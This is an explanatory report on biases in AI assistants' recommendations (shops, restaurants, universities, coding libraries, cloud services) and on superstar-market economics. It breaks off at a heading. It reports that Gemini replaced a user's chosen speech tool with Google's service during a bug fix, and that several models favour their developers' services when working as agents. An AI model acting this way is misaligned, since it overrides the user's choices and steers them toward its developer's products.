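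Some kinds of detail help large companies instead. Dasilva (2026), in *Lightspeed Commerce CEO*, describes a study of 460,000 shopping answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI products. Small shops received about 30% of top recommendations when people were browsing, but 10% when they asked for a specific branded product. The assistants could have been right, since big chains may be more likely to stock the named product. Adding the word "independent" to the request more than doubled small shops' share. Dasilva runs Lightspeed, which sells software to shops and carried out the study with a company called Vaer AI. Both companies have an interest in retailers worrying about their visibility.

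Describing the user can also change the answer, because models make assumptions about who is asking. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models to recommend restaurants for 320 invented people who differed in income, age, sex and whether they lived nearby. When choosing from the same list, the models sent people with the highest incomes to restaurants where customers spent more than twice as much as at those chosen for people with the lowest incomes. The restaurants chosen for the highest-income group also had 37% fewer visits. When the researchers gave everyone the same generous budget, the richest group still got restaurants that cost $13.30 more per transaction. The models moved these users away from the most popular places based on a stereotype rather than anything they asked for.

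### Favourites across nine kinds of user

Rienecker and colleagues looked for model preferences that stay the same whoever is asking. They defined nine kinds of user, including people on a budget, people concerned about the environment and people who want the newest technology. They used GPT-4o to write 23 questions for each kind of user on each of ten topics, 2,070 in total, and recorded the first five recommendations in each answer. The table shows each model's most frequent recommendation for six of the topics, and the share of answers that included it.

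| Topic | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Tesla, 90.7% | Tesla, 92.2% | Tesla, 88.9% |
| Smartphones | Samsung, 91.0% | Samsung, 97.1% | Samsung, 100% |
| Running shoes | Brooks, 69.8% | Nike, 85.9% | Nike, 72.5% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott, 64.4% | Marriott, 77.2% | Marriott, 42.5% |
| Universities | Stanford, 84.6% | Stanford, 64.4% | Stanford, 48.3% |
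| Weekend cities | Asheville, 30.6% | Portland, 28.0% | Paris, 51.2% |

Averaged over all ten topics, the favourite appeared in between 70% and 76% of answers. Rienecker and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences persist regardless of the user. This goes further than the data, because an assistant could include Tesla in nearly every answer and still change the other four cars, or move Tesla from first place to fifth. They also report correlations above 0.95 between repeated rounds of the laptop questions. Each round used the same 207 questions, so the correlations show that the totals are repeatable, not that a student on a budget and a professional film editor get the same advice.

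### American options and home-country preference

The same study found that models favoured American options. For each kind of user, Rienecker and colleagues counted recommendations by the region where the company or institution was based and calculated

ln((American + 0.5) / (European + 0.5)),

where the 0.5 avoids division by zero. They did the same for American and Asian options and averaged the results over the nine kinds of user. Converted back from logarithms, these averages give the typical number of American recommendations for each European or Asian one.

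| Topic | Compared with | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Europe | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Electric cars | Asia | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Smartphones | Europe | 11.7 | 18.0 | 4.1 |
| Smartphones | Asia | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Universities | Europe | 11.7 | 8.6 | 13.2 |
| Universities | Asia | 42 | 143 | 140 |
| Weekend cities | Europe | 47 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Weekend cities | Asia | 47 | 15 | 1.4 |

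The paper reports that the ratios for Gemini and GPT approached or exceeded 7 to 1 in all comparisons, but its results for electric cars and smartphones contradict this. The largest ratios also need careful interpretation, because if a model recommends no Asian universities, the formula divides the American count by 0.5, and the ratio then mainly reflects how many questions the researchers asked. The researchers had also dropped any option that appeared in under 5% of answers, which makes a count of zero more likely for regions with many rarely named options.

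A high ratio alone isn't evidence of bias. Europe, for example, has few large smartphone makers. Universities are a better test, because the top ten in the 2025 QS world ranking included five European universities, four American and one Asian. GPT-4o still recommended more than eight American universities for each European one.

Gemini's ten most frequent recommendations for weekend trips were all American cities. The researchers asked from Sweden, where suggestions such as Asheville, North Carolina, are impractical for a weekend. But they wrote in English and did not say where they were, so the models may have given answers suited to an American user. Adding a location might correct much of this, though the researchers did not test it.

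DeepSeek is a Chinese company, but its model also recommended more American than Asian electric cars and universities, so the preference doesn't simply follow the developer's home country. A plausible explanation for all three models is heavy coverage of America in English-language training text. The models date from 2024 and were tested in March 2025, so the exact ratios may no longer hold.

A model's country of origin seems to affect how often it mentions Chinese brands. *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Chinese and international models on 1,909 English queries. The Chinese models mentioned Chinese brands in 96.8% of relevant answers, compared with 31.2% for the international models. For Western brands, the figures were much closer, at 81.3% and 72.1%. Since every query was in English, the language of the request can't explain the gap. Chinese developers may use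 more Chinese text in training, but these figures don't show how much of the gap comes from that and how much comes from choices made in later training stages.

### Restaurants that no assistant names

Local businesses are left out even more often, because there are so many and little is written about most of them. Chen and colleagues asked models for ten restaurants near each of 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. On average, a model never named 94.2% of the food venues within five kilometres, even after answering for all 320 invented people. Newer models did slightly better, with GPT-4o mini missing 97.7% and GPT-6 Luna missing 91.1%.

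Lack of knowledge was one cause, since 31.1% of the names the models gave matched no real local venue. To remove this cause, the researchers gave the models lists of 100 real venues and asked them to choose ten for each person. The models still never chose 41.5% of the venues. If they had picked at random, the chance of missing a given venue 320 times in a row would have been practically zero. All five models left out the same 18.8% of the venues, compared with 2.0% expected if their omissions had been independent.

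Chen and colleagues describe this as selective attention that persists even when models have complete information. But the lists contained only names and addresses, without menus, prices or ratings, so a model with no other information about a café had little basis for choosing it. A venue's number of Yelp reviews predicted its selection about 14 times as strongly as its rating did.

Fame seems to matter less when the model has more information. In a separate experiment, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one page. The page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real brand and product names than under invented ones. The researchers also tried other real brands on the page while keeping the invented product name. With a lesser-known brand, the page ranked 0.19 places higher than with an invented brand. With a better-known brand, it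 did not rank detectably higher than with the lesser-known one.

This suggests that small real brands escape some of the disadvantage of invented names, which helps answer a question that Chu and Hou's experiments left open. However, assistants had already mentioned each of the lesser-known brands in answer to the same question, so none was completely obscure. For brands like these, getting onto the list may be harder than competing once on it.

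Models can send more business to small restaurants as a group even if they leave most of them out. In a simulation where 10% of dining decisions followed the models' recommendations, Chen and colleagues estimated that an average McDonald's would lose about $42,000 a year and an average independent restaurant would gain about $14,000. The gain would go to the independent restaurants that models recommend, while those that models never name would lose customers.

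### What web search changes

Web search could in principle let AI assistants find the options they leave out. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) tested this against a list of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search, answered 96 requests from people such as remote workers, couples and families. They answered each request several times.

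The assistants made 9,791 recommendations but named only 689 venues, leaving out 85.6% of venues. Recommendations spread at random would have missed about 13%. Some venues may have suited none of the eight kinds of customer in the test, but the assistants never recommended 72.6% of even the places with at least 50 Google ratings. No single venue dominated, as the most recommended café received only 1.9% of all recommendations.

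After adjustment for other factors, venues with their own website had 1.92 times the odds of being recommended. Listed prices, more reviews and more mentions on other sites also went with higher odds. Star rating had no detectable effect on whether a venue appeared, but among those that did, better-rated venues were more likely to come first. These are correlations, and a café that maintains a website may also be better run. Norly, which discloses a commercial interest in the subject, funded and conducted the study, but it published its analysis plan before collecting the main data.

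Comparing the same model with and without search gives clearer evidence about what search adds. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked an OpenAI model for doctors, nursing homes, hospitals and financial advisers in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, then checked the names it gave against official registers.

| Provider | Real match without search | Real match with search |
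|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10.8% | 63.9% |
| Nursing homes | 32.7% | 71.2% |
| Hospitals | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Financial advisers | 44.1% | 51.8% |

The true shares are somewhat higher, because a provider in a suburb or under a new name counted as unmatched. For financial advisers, search also shifted the matched recommendations toward smaller local firms, and the share going to firms with more than 100 employees fell from 55% to 13%. Matches for doctors, hospitals and advisers were also less common in smaller cities without search, but with search a slight difference remained only for hospitals.

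This is the best evidence that search can help small providers, but the finding doesn't extend to every market. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna web search, the share of restaurants it never named rose in three of the five cities and fell in none. Monaco and colleagues found that web search barely changed the advantage of brands that people often look up on Google. Brands with ten times as many Google searches had 0.87 more mentions per 100 answers without web search and 0.89 more with it. Gemini searched in only 44% of the answers where it could, which would hide part of any difference, but GPT-5.5 searched in 98%.

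One reason may be that a model's memory affects what it searches for. Among the travel brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned, 45% of those in the most popular fifth were in its first search query, before it had seen any web page, compared with 7% of those in the least popular fifth. The gap was smaller for insurance, and there was no clear difference in the other two sectors. Ibrahim and Zaki asked for a provider in a named city, which may have led the model to local directories instead of brands in its memory.

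Search results also reflect who gets written about. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found that AI search engines rely heavily on third-party articles and reviews, and favour big brands over niche ones. In the study that Dasilva describes, small and large retailers each made up about 38% of the sources, but large chains received 52% of the top recommendations and small retailers 20%. Dasilva doesn't say whether the small shops had comparable prices and stock.

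Whether search leads to better choices depends on the sources it finds. For nursing homes, 35.8% of the citations that Ibrahim and Zaki collected pointed to government sites, mostly Medicare's comparison service. The recommended homes averaged 4.44 stars out of five with search and 3.40 without, compared with 2.88 for all homes in the same areas. For doctors, only 0.3% of citations pointed to government sites, and most of the rest pointed to health companies' marketing and appointment-booking pages. With search, the recommended doctors were real, but the researchers found no sign that they were better than average.

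## Which libraries, languages and services coding assistants choose

A coding agent can act on its own choice, whereas someone who asks an assistant to recommend a doctor or a hiking jacket still has to book the appointment or buy the jacket. When a programmer types "add a database", the agent may pick one, install it and write code around it before the programmer has compared any alternatives.

A library is ready-made code that does a particular job, such as drawing charts. A framework is a larger body of ready-made code that gives a program its overall structure, and the programmer fills in the parts specific to the project. A dependency is any outside code that a program needs to run, so adding a library adds a dependency, which somebody has to keep up to date for as long as people use the program. Agents also choose programming languages and paid services, such as card payment processing.

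### NumPy where the reference solution has none

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its percentages describe those models and may not hold for current assistants.

In the first experiment, the models solved 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a test collection with a reference solution for each task. The task descriptions did not name the libraries in those solutions. The models answered each task three times, and the prompt required them to use at least one external library, meaning one that does not come with Python. Of the reference solutions, 305 did not use NumPy, a library for numerical calculation. At least one model used it in 192 of those 305 tasks, and individual models used it in 76 to 165 of them.

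One task, for example, is to generate lists of random integers and calculate the mean of each list. Python can do this without an external library, so NumPy would add a dependency for very little benefit. But a reference solution is only one way to solve a task, and the instruction to use an external library may have led models to choose a familiar one. The researchers tested the instruction's effect on two of the models. Removing it made little difference to which libraries the models used, but telling them to use only what comes with Python "unless strictly necessary" did reduce their use of external libraries.

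Twist and colleagues also see a lack of diversity in the number of libraries each model used, which was between 32 and 39. That is few compared with the more than 7,000 Python libraries that had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025. But the reference solutions used only 34 libraries in total, so the small number seems to come from the tasks as much as from the models.

Comparisons between rival libraries are more informative. The researchers described five kinds of new project and had each model write the initial code 100 times. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, which dates from 2018. FastAPI was gaining stars (a kind of public bookmark) faster on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. In the benchmark tasks, the models often used the data library pandas and never used Polars, a newer alternative that was gaining stars twice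 as fast. Some of this is due to timing, since one model's training text ended in September 2021, before most of that growth.

For distributed computing, which spreads work over several machines, the models used Dask in 52% of responses, Ray in 16% and Celery in 0.4%. This doesn't fit a preference for the most popular or the oldest library, because Ray and Celery both had more stars than Dask, and Celery is six years older. Dask works closely with NumPy and pandas, so a habit of writing data-analysis code may explain the result better than general popularity.

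Models also use well-known libraries when they answer real questions. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) put 112 Python questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow to six models from 2024. The external libraries in the answers had a median of 6,962 GitHub stars and a median age of almost eight years. These medians alone don't establish popularity bias, because people who answer such questions may use equally old and popular libraries.

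### Recommending one language and writing another

Twist and colleagues then let the models choose the programming language. They picked five kinds of project for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. Python runs slowly compared with languages such as C++ and Rust. Across eight models and five projects, Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations (58%), and JavaScript in eight. No model used Rust in any response.

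The models could name alternatives to the languages they usually chose. When asked to rank the best languages for each project, they put the language they used most in first place in only 7 of the 40 combinations. GPT-4o-mini, for example, ranked Go first and Rust second for a web server with many simultaneous users. When it wrote the server, it used JavaScript in 73% of responses, Python in 28% and Go in 2%.

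This resembles Parikh's finding that models name Chrome but recommend Firefox, and the same explanation may apply. People writing about fast web servers may often recommend Rust, while code that follows a plain request for a program may mostly be Python. A model could learn both patterns without connecting them. Nobody has measured either pattern in these models' training data, so this explanation is a guess.

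Using a different language from the one it recommends isn't necessarily a mistake on the model's part, because "write the initial code" could mean a first draft, and more people can read Python than Rust. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) also argues that models write better code in popular languages. If so, that would be a practical reason to use one. But a user who gets a Python trading platform doesn't learn that the same model would have recommended another language.

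Twist and colleagues doubt that Python leads because of how much of it is on GitHub. Python had the most contributors there only in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub's code should produce a more balanced mix of languages. They suggest that developers either included extra Python in the training text or encouraged its use in later stages. Sampling settings don't seem to be responsible. When the researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 1.5 for two models, the most used language stayed the same for every project.

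Newer models still seem to rely on Python, though the evidence is limited. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* tested five recent models as coding agents on problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. When the required language was unfamiliar to them, agents sometimes wrote a prototype in Python first. But the task fixed the final language, so the result doesn't show which language these models would choose if the user didn't specify one.

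### What agents add to existing projects

Most professional programming work changes existing software, where earlier programmers have made many of the choices. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. The changes were to 1,832 public projects with more than 100 stars each.

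Of the pull requests, 345 (1.3%) added a new dependency. The software that searched for new dependencies may have missed some, as it found them in just nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, even though developers commonly add small libraries in those languages. Even so, agents seem to rarely add dependencies once a project is under way.

The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. Twist and Zhang contrast this with the narrow preferences of models tested without a project, and suggest that context and autonomy encourage broader use. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because an agent editing a React project will import React even if it would have chosen something else, so nearly 2,000 varied projects will produce a varied list of libraries.

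New dependencies are better evidence of the agents' own choices. The 345 pull requests added 2,128 of them across 1,119 different libraries, which is fairly diverse, although a few pull requests that created whole new projects account for much of that diversity. NumPy appeared in 21 of the 200 Python pull requests that added dependencies, and requests, a library for fetching web pages, appeared in 24. Neither comes close to the near-universal use of a single library that Twist and colleagues found in some of their new projects. But some of the people who set the agents' tasks may have specified the library.

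### What Claude Code installs in a new project

A coding assistant has more choices to make in a new project. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) ran Anthropic's coding agent on four small starter projects: a web application, a Python data service, an invoice tracker that runs in the browser and a command-line tool. They wrote 100 prompts that named no tools, such as "how do i deploy this?" and "add user authentication", with five wordings for each of 20 categories.

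They ran the prompts that suited each project three times with each of three models, and reset the project after every prompt. This produced 2,430 responses. Claude then read each response and could identify the main tool in 2,073 of them. In 136 responses, about 6%, the agent asked a clarifying question instead of choosing.

Ong and Vikati published the study through Amplifying, a company that also sells private benchmarks to toolmakers who want to know how often agents pick their products. Amplifying therefore benefits if toolmakers believe these choices matter. In mid-2026, Amplifying repeated the prompts with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, for *What Fable Actually Chooses*, and identified a main choice in 761 of 810 responses.

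The table shows the most common choice in seven categories. "Custom code" means that the agent wrote the feature itself.

| Category | Three models, February 2026 | Fable 5, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic testing and release | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Database | PostgreSQL, 58% | PostgreSQL, 53% |
| Testing library | Vitest, 59% | Vitest, 59% |
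| Tracking what a web page displays | Zustand, 65% | TanStack Query, 53% |
| Caching (storing results for reuse) | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |
| Feature flags (switches for parts of a program) | Custom code, 69% | Custom code, 71% |

GitHub Actions and Stripe are about as close to a single default as any brand in this research. The percentages come from small samples, though. Stripe's 100%, for example, is based on 21 answers to a handful of prompts. Convenience may also contribute, since GitHub Actions is part of GitHub, where many programmers already keep their code, and choosing it often means they don't need another account.

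Yet some long-established tools were never the first choice. In the February study, the models mentioned Redux, a library for tracking what a web page displays, 23 times and offered it as an alternative twice, but never chose it. They mentioned MongoDB, a database, 30 times and offered it as an alternative 17 times, but never chose it either. Fable 5 named MongoDB in a third of its database answers without choosing it once, and did not mention Redux at all in the relevant category. The models mention MongoDB too often for unfamiliarity to explain why they never choose it.

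Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't separate a tool's quality from its frequency in the training text. This applies to Redux as well as Stripe, because programmers who write about newer tools may often criticize Redux.

The models' choices also depended on the project. In February, they always chose the hosting service Vercel for the two web projects written in TypeScript, but mostly chose Railway for the Python service. Fable 5's most common choice changed with the project in 13 of the 20 categories. Some recommendations only repeated what the project already used, such as the framework FastAPI for a project written in FastAPI. A coding agent can read the code before it answers, so a prompt like "how do i deploy this?" is less vague than it looks. A shopping assistant asked for the "best running shoe" usually has no comparable context.

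### When the agent writes the code itself

Custom code was the most common answer overall in both studies, and its share grew. It made up 11% of choices with Sonnet 4.5, the weakest of the three models in February, and 21.4% with Fable 5. Opus 4.8, another newer model, reached 20.5% on the same prompts. For caching, custom code rose from 0% with Sonnet 4.5 to 57% with Fable 5.

Redis, a popular caching tool, fell from 42% of first choices in caching among older models to 21% among newer ones. Frequency in training data alone doesn't easily explain the drop, because Redis has existed since 2009 and the newer models' training data could include at least as much about it. Amplifying attributes the drop to ability, since a model that can write a reliable small cache has less reason to choose Redis. The study can't confirm this because the models differ in many other ways, including how Anthropic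 trained them after pretraining.

An option that an agent can't set up alone is at a disadvantage, however popular it is. In one response, Fable 5 wrote its own login system and explained that the service Supabase needs an account and access keys "only you can create".

The wording of the prompt also affects the choice. The prompt "add feature flags" mostly led to custom code, but when a prompt asked which feature-flag service to use, Fable 5 chose PostHog nine times out of nine. LaunchDarkly, an older specialist in feature flags, had 21% of first choices in February and none with Fable 5. Most responses in this category used neither service, but a test that asked only which service to use would suggest that PostHog had replaced LaunchDarkly.

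When an assistant writes a feature itself instead of using a well-known tool, it may still recommend that tool for later. All 16 of Fable 5's custom caches came with a note naming Redis as the replacement if the project grew. Across all categories, 53 of the 163 pieces of custom code came with a similar note naming a specific product. Amplifying describes these notes as deferred sales, which is optimistic because it is unknown whether programmers later follow them.

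### Codex and Claude Code on the same prompts

If frequency in public text decided these choices, agents from different developers should mostly agree. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, with Claude Code, running Opus 4.6. The two agents answered 60 prompts in 12 categories across five projects and made 1,452 identifiable choices.

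Claude Code and Codex had the same most common answer in seven categories. The answer was custom code in six of them and Grafana, a tool for monitoring software, in the seventh. Codex chose Cloudflare more often for running small programs close to users (49%, compared with 9% for Claude Code), while Claude Code chose Twilio more often for text messages (59%, compared with 25% for Codex).

Two of the largest differences involved products that the agents' developers own. Codex chose Statsig, a feature-flag service that OpenAI bought, in 27% of its answers, and Claude Code never did. Claude Code chose Bun, a JavaScript runtime that Anthropic owns, in 63% of its answers, compared with 13% for Codex.

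Amplifying cautions that these gaps are correlations, and the dates support that caution for Bun. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, but Amplifying says Opus 4.6's training data ends in August 2025. The model can't have learned about the purchase from that data, although Anthropic could have influenced its choices in other ways. At least one prompt also asked for "something faster" than the project's current software, and Bun is known for speed. Both agents received that prompt, so it can't explain the gap between them, but it probably raised Bun's share with both. The Bun comparison also uses only 30 responses per agent.

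### Separating popularity from a developer's own services

A Google model might pick Google's services because it favours its developer or because those services are popular. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBench, a test designed to separate these explanations by comparing models from companies that sell such services with models from companies that don't.

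The test has 20 programming scenarios, such as translating text or storing files, for which several companies sell comparable services. Ten models came from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. The researchers counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's because the two companies are partners. Three control models came from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no known connection to the services in the test.

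For each scenario s, let m(s) be the share of a model's answers that use its own company's services, and c(s) the share of the control models' answers that use those same services. The model's excess is

Σ w(s) × (m(s) − c(s)),

where w(s) is the share of the model's answers that belong to scenario s. If the control models choose Google 40% of the time and a Google model does so 55% of the time, the excess is 15 percentage points. The 40% that any model might choose, because Google's services are popular or good, drops out.

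In one task that involved sending messages between programs, every model except Amazon's wrote code for Google's service, and Amazon's models wrote code for Amazon's. Google's models chose Google as often as the controls did, so their excess is zero. Without that comparison, their choices would have wrongly suggested self-preference.

Across 15,600 answers to single requests, six of the ten models had a statistically significant excess. The researchers then had seven of the ten, along with the controls, write a ten-file project as agents. Four of the files matched the single requests, so the results can be compared directly.

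| Model | Own services | Excess, single requests | Excess, working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI and Microsoft | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Below zero | +16.3 points |

When working as agents, all seven models favoured their own company's services, and in six of them the preference was significantly stronger than in single requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from disfavouring its company's services in single requests to favouring them as an agent. Testing an assistant only with single requests can therefore miss a preference that appears when it works as an agent.

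Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce the excess. When the prompt included documented options from several companies, Nova Pro's excess as an agent fell from 51.0 to 10.6 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 13.1 to 19.6.

The first choice of company also tended to carry over to later files. Each project included four files for unrelated jobs, such as translation in a project about messaging. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of the choices in these later files. When GPT-5.4 Mini started with a service from its own company, that company accounted for 79.3%. Catal and colleagues say this could lead to lock-in, where leaving a company's services becomes too expensive. But using a single company can be sensible, since it means one account and one bill. The figures also cover only projects that began with the model's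 own company, so they don't show that models stick to their own company more than they would to a rival.

VIBench controls for the popularity that all models share, but not for every difference in their training data. Google may train its models on more Google documentation than DeepSeek does, and a Google model could then favour Google's services simply because it saw them more often. Catal and colleagues therefore say that their results are not evidence of intent. The excess shows that a model's developer affects which services it favours, but not how.

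*The Invisible Hand* measured how unevenly models from 2023 and 2024 used different companies' services when writing code for 30 scenarios, and found a median Gini coefficient of 0.80. A scenario with ten companies would have that coefficient if one company got 90% of the choices and the other nine split the rest equally. The most uneven scenario was speech recognition, where DeepSeek's model used Google in 98.6% of its answers. DeepSeek gains nothing from sending programmers to Google, so self-preference can't explain that figure, but popularity, quality or ease of use could.

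The prompts in that study asked for "open-source services", meaning services whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, which makes the preference for Google more surprising. One of the researchers also asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a speech-recognition program that used the free tool Dragonfly. Gemini replaced Dragonfly with Google's service, while GPT-3.5 fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly. This is a single anecdote about a Google model, but overriding a tool the user has already chosen is worse than having a biased default when the user hasn't specified one.

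### Use, old code and the model's choice

In software, the most used option, the one that appears most often in training text and the one the model chooses can be three different options, although the entrenchment argument treats them as the same.

Programming language use can change quickly. *AI Convenience Loops Are Reshaping Language Choice*, a newsletter post by robbyb910, reports GitHub's finding that TypeScript became the most used language on the site by August 2025, after growing 66% in a year. A model's training text includes code from many earlier years, much of it from abandoned projects. Even an exact count of that code would reflect past use and understate the importance of a language that has just taken the lead.

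The model's choice can differ from both. Redux and MongoDB have been in use for many years, so the training text probably contains a lot of code and advice about them, yet Claude Code never made either its first choice. In several categories it preferred newer tools, such as Zustand and Drizzle. Twist and colleagues found the reverse in older models, which preferred Flask to FastAPI and pandas to Polars. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different categories, so they can't show that models have become more likely to choose newer tools, only that models don't always choose the established one.

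Researchers could test whether models choose libraries because they are common in code. They could search an open training corpus, such as the one used to train the OLMo models, and count how often code imports Redux and how often it imports Zustand. They could then ask a model trained on that corpus to start a web project. If Redux appeared far more often but the model chose Zustand, frequency in code could not be the main cause of the choice. Counting the sentences that recommend each library would test whether advice matters more.

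People can also override the default. Ronacher (2026) observed in *Fast and Hard Code* that people who work with agents increasingly choose Rust and Zig, two demanding languages that produce fast programs. The agent writes the difficult code, so programmers no longer need to know a language well before they use it, and Ronacher thinks a language's reputation now counts for more. These are one programmer's impressions, and the examples come from companies such as Cloudflare and Vercel, whose engineers know which language they want. A beginner who asks only for "a fast web server" leaves the choice of language to the model.

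## Superstar markets and whether assistants' choices concentrate them

One beginner who accepts whatever language a coding agent picks has no visible effect on the market for programming languages. The argument that assistants entrench dominant options therefore relies on its fourth premise, that so many people use the same few models that the effect on markets is large. That depends on how markets turn small advantages into large ones, whether people follow the advice, and whether different models give the same advice.

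### How a slightly better seller takes most of the sales

In a superstar market, small differences in quality or fame produce very large differences in sales. Sherwin Rosen explained these markets in a 1981 article, *The Economics of Superstars*, using two conditions. The first is that lower quality is a poor substitute for higher quality, just as several mediocre concerts don't make up for missing an excellent one. The second is that sellers can serve extra customers very cheaply. A singer in a theatre can reach only the people in the room, which leaves audiences for other singers. Recordings let everyone hear the best singer, so a small lead in talent can attract most of the listeners.

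An artist who takes most of the sales doesn't necessarily get rich. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, illustrates this with a simplified version of an argument by the economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot. Two buyers would each pay up to $1 for one artist's work and up to $2 for a better artist's. If each artist can serve only one buyer, they charge $1 and $2. If copying is free, the better artist can sell to both buyers, but only for $1 each, and so still earns $2. If the better artist charged $1.50, each buyer would come out 50 cents ahead, and the other artist could win them both by charging 25 cents, which would leave each buyer 75 cents ahead.

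Concentration of this kind can be good for buyers, since they all get the better product. An assistant could cause it by giving accurate advice. If people buy a worse moisturizer today because they can't compare ingredients, an assistant that can compare them would move sales towards the best one. So a rise in concentration after assistants spread would not be enough to show popularity bias.

### Stars who are no better than their rivals

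Adler's own theory, first published in 1985, doesn't require a difference in talent. People enjoy music more when they know more about it, and they learn by listening, talking to friends and reading the press. All of this is easier with an artist whom other people also follow, so listeners gain by choosing what others choose. If one of several equally good artists happens to attract a few more fans, new listeners have a reason to prefer that artist, and the lead grows. Artists can also buy an early lead, for example by paying disc jockeys to play their songs.

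In this theory, an equally talented rival can't win by charging less, because a lower price doesn't make up for having nobody to discuss the music with. The star's lead also looks deserved, because listeners know the star's work better, so they enjoy it more and conclude that the other artists are worse. Adler argues that a fair comparison would need listeners who know both artists equally well. This makes it harder to use praise in training text as evidence of quality, since some of that praise may result from popularity.

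### The same music market, run eight times

A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether the same star would have won again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by creating several copies of one market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

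A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero. The researchers used downloads by the group that saw no counts as a measure of each song's quality.

The researchers ran two experiments, with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the group without counts. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column, and people in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs at the top.

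In both experiments, downloads were more unequal by the Gini coefficient in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and the inequality was greater in experiment 2. The winners were also harder to predict, because a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

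Experiment 2 doesn't isolate the effect of knowing what others chose. People in the worlds saw a ranked list while the comparison group saw one in random order, so some people may have clicked on an option just because it was at the top. This makes the result more relevant to assistants, which usually show no sales figures but do put one option first.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, researchers showed people an inverted version of the songs' true popularity. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, although the inversion did not sustain itself across the market as a whole. An assistant's default could become popular in the same way, even if it began as an accident of training.

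The eight worlds also suggest that a shared assistant could make a market more concentrated. Groups that choose separately can favor different songs, which makes total downloads less concentrated than downloads within each group. If everyone relied on the same assistant, they could act more like a single group and favor the same songs.

### More variety for each person and less for the market

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, modelled a shop whose recommendations depend on its past sales. It sells two products. Without recommendations, a customer buys product A with probability p. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer accepts the recommendation with probability r. The probability that the next customer buys A is therefore

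p(1 − r) + r if A is ahead, and

p(1 − r) if A is behind.

If p is 0.90 and r is 0.25, A's market share settles at 93%, slightly higher than without recommendations. If p is 0.55 and r is 0.75, A's share settles at either 89% or 14%, depending on which product gets ahead early, so B can win most of the market even though most customers would have preferred A. Recommendations can also reduce concentration. If p is 0.60 and r is 0.25, A's share settles at either 70% or 45%, and a split of 45 to 55 is more even than the original 60 to 40.

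Fleder and Hosanagar also show that each customer can buy a wider variety of products while total sales become less varied. Suppose ten runners each buy four pairs of shoes, and each buys only from a different one of ten brands. Each brand has 10% of sales, and the Gini coefficient is 0. An assistant then persuades every runner to buy two of the four pairs from the first brand. Nine of the runners now buy two brands instead of one, but the first brand has 55% of sales, the others have 5% each, and the Gini coefficient has risen to 0.45.

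Crooked Timber's *Tom Slee on monopoly populism and cultural niches* describes a simulation of the same effect. Customers tried an average of 3.5 different products over 75 choices with an online recommender and 2.4 without one. Slee picked these runs to show that the effect is possible, so they don't measure how common it is, but they do show that people can't judge the effect on the market from their own experience. Someone who discovers a new running shoe through ChatGPT can't tell whether a million other people discovered the same one.

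The effect also depends on what the recommendations replace. Fleder and Hosanagar note that a recommender can increase variety if people previously relied on a bestseller list, which favours popular products even more than the recommender does. An assistant may likewise spread sales across more products if its users previously bought the top item on a retailer's page, but concentrate sales if they previously asked at a specialist shop.

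### Which conditions hold for an assistant

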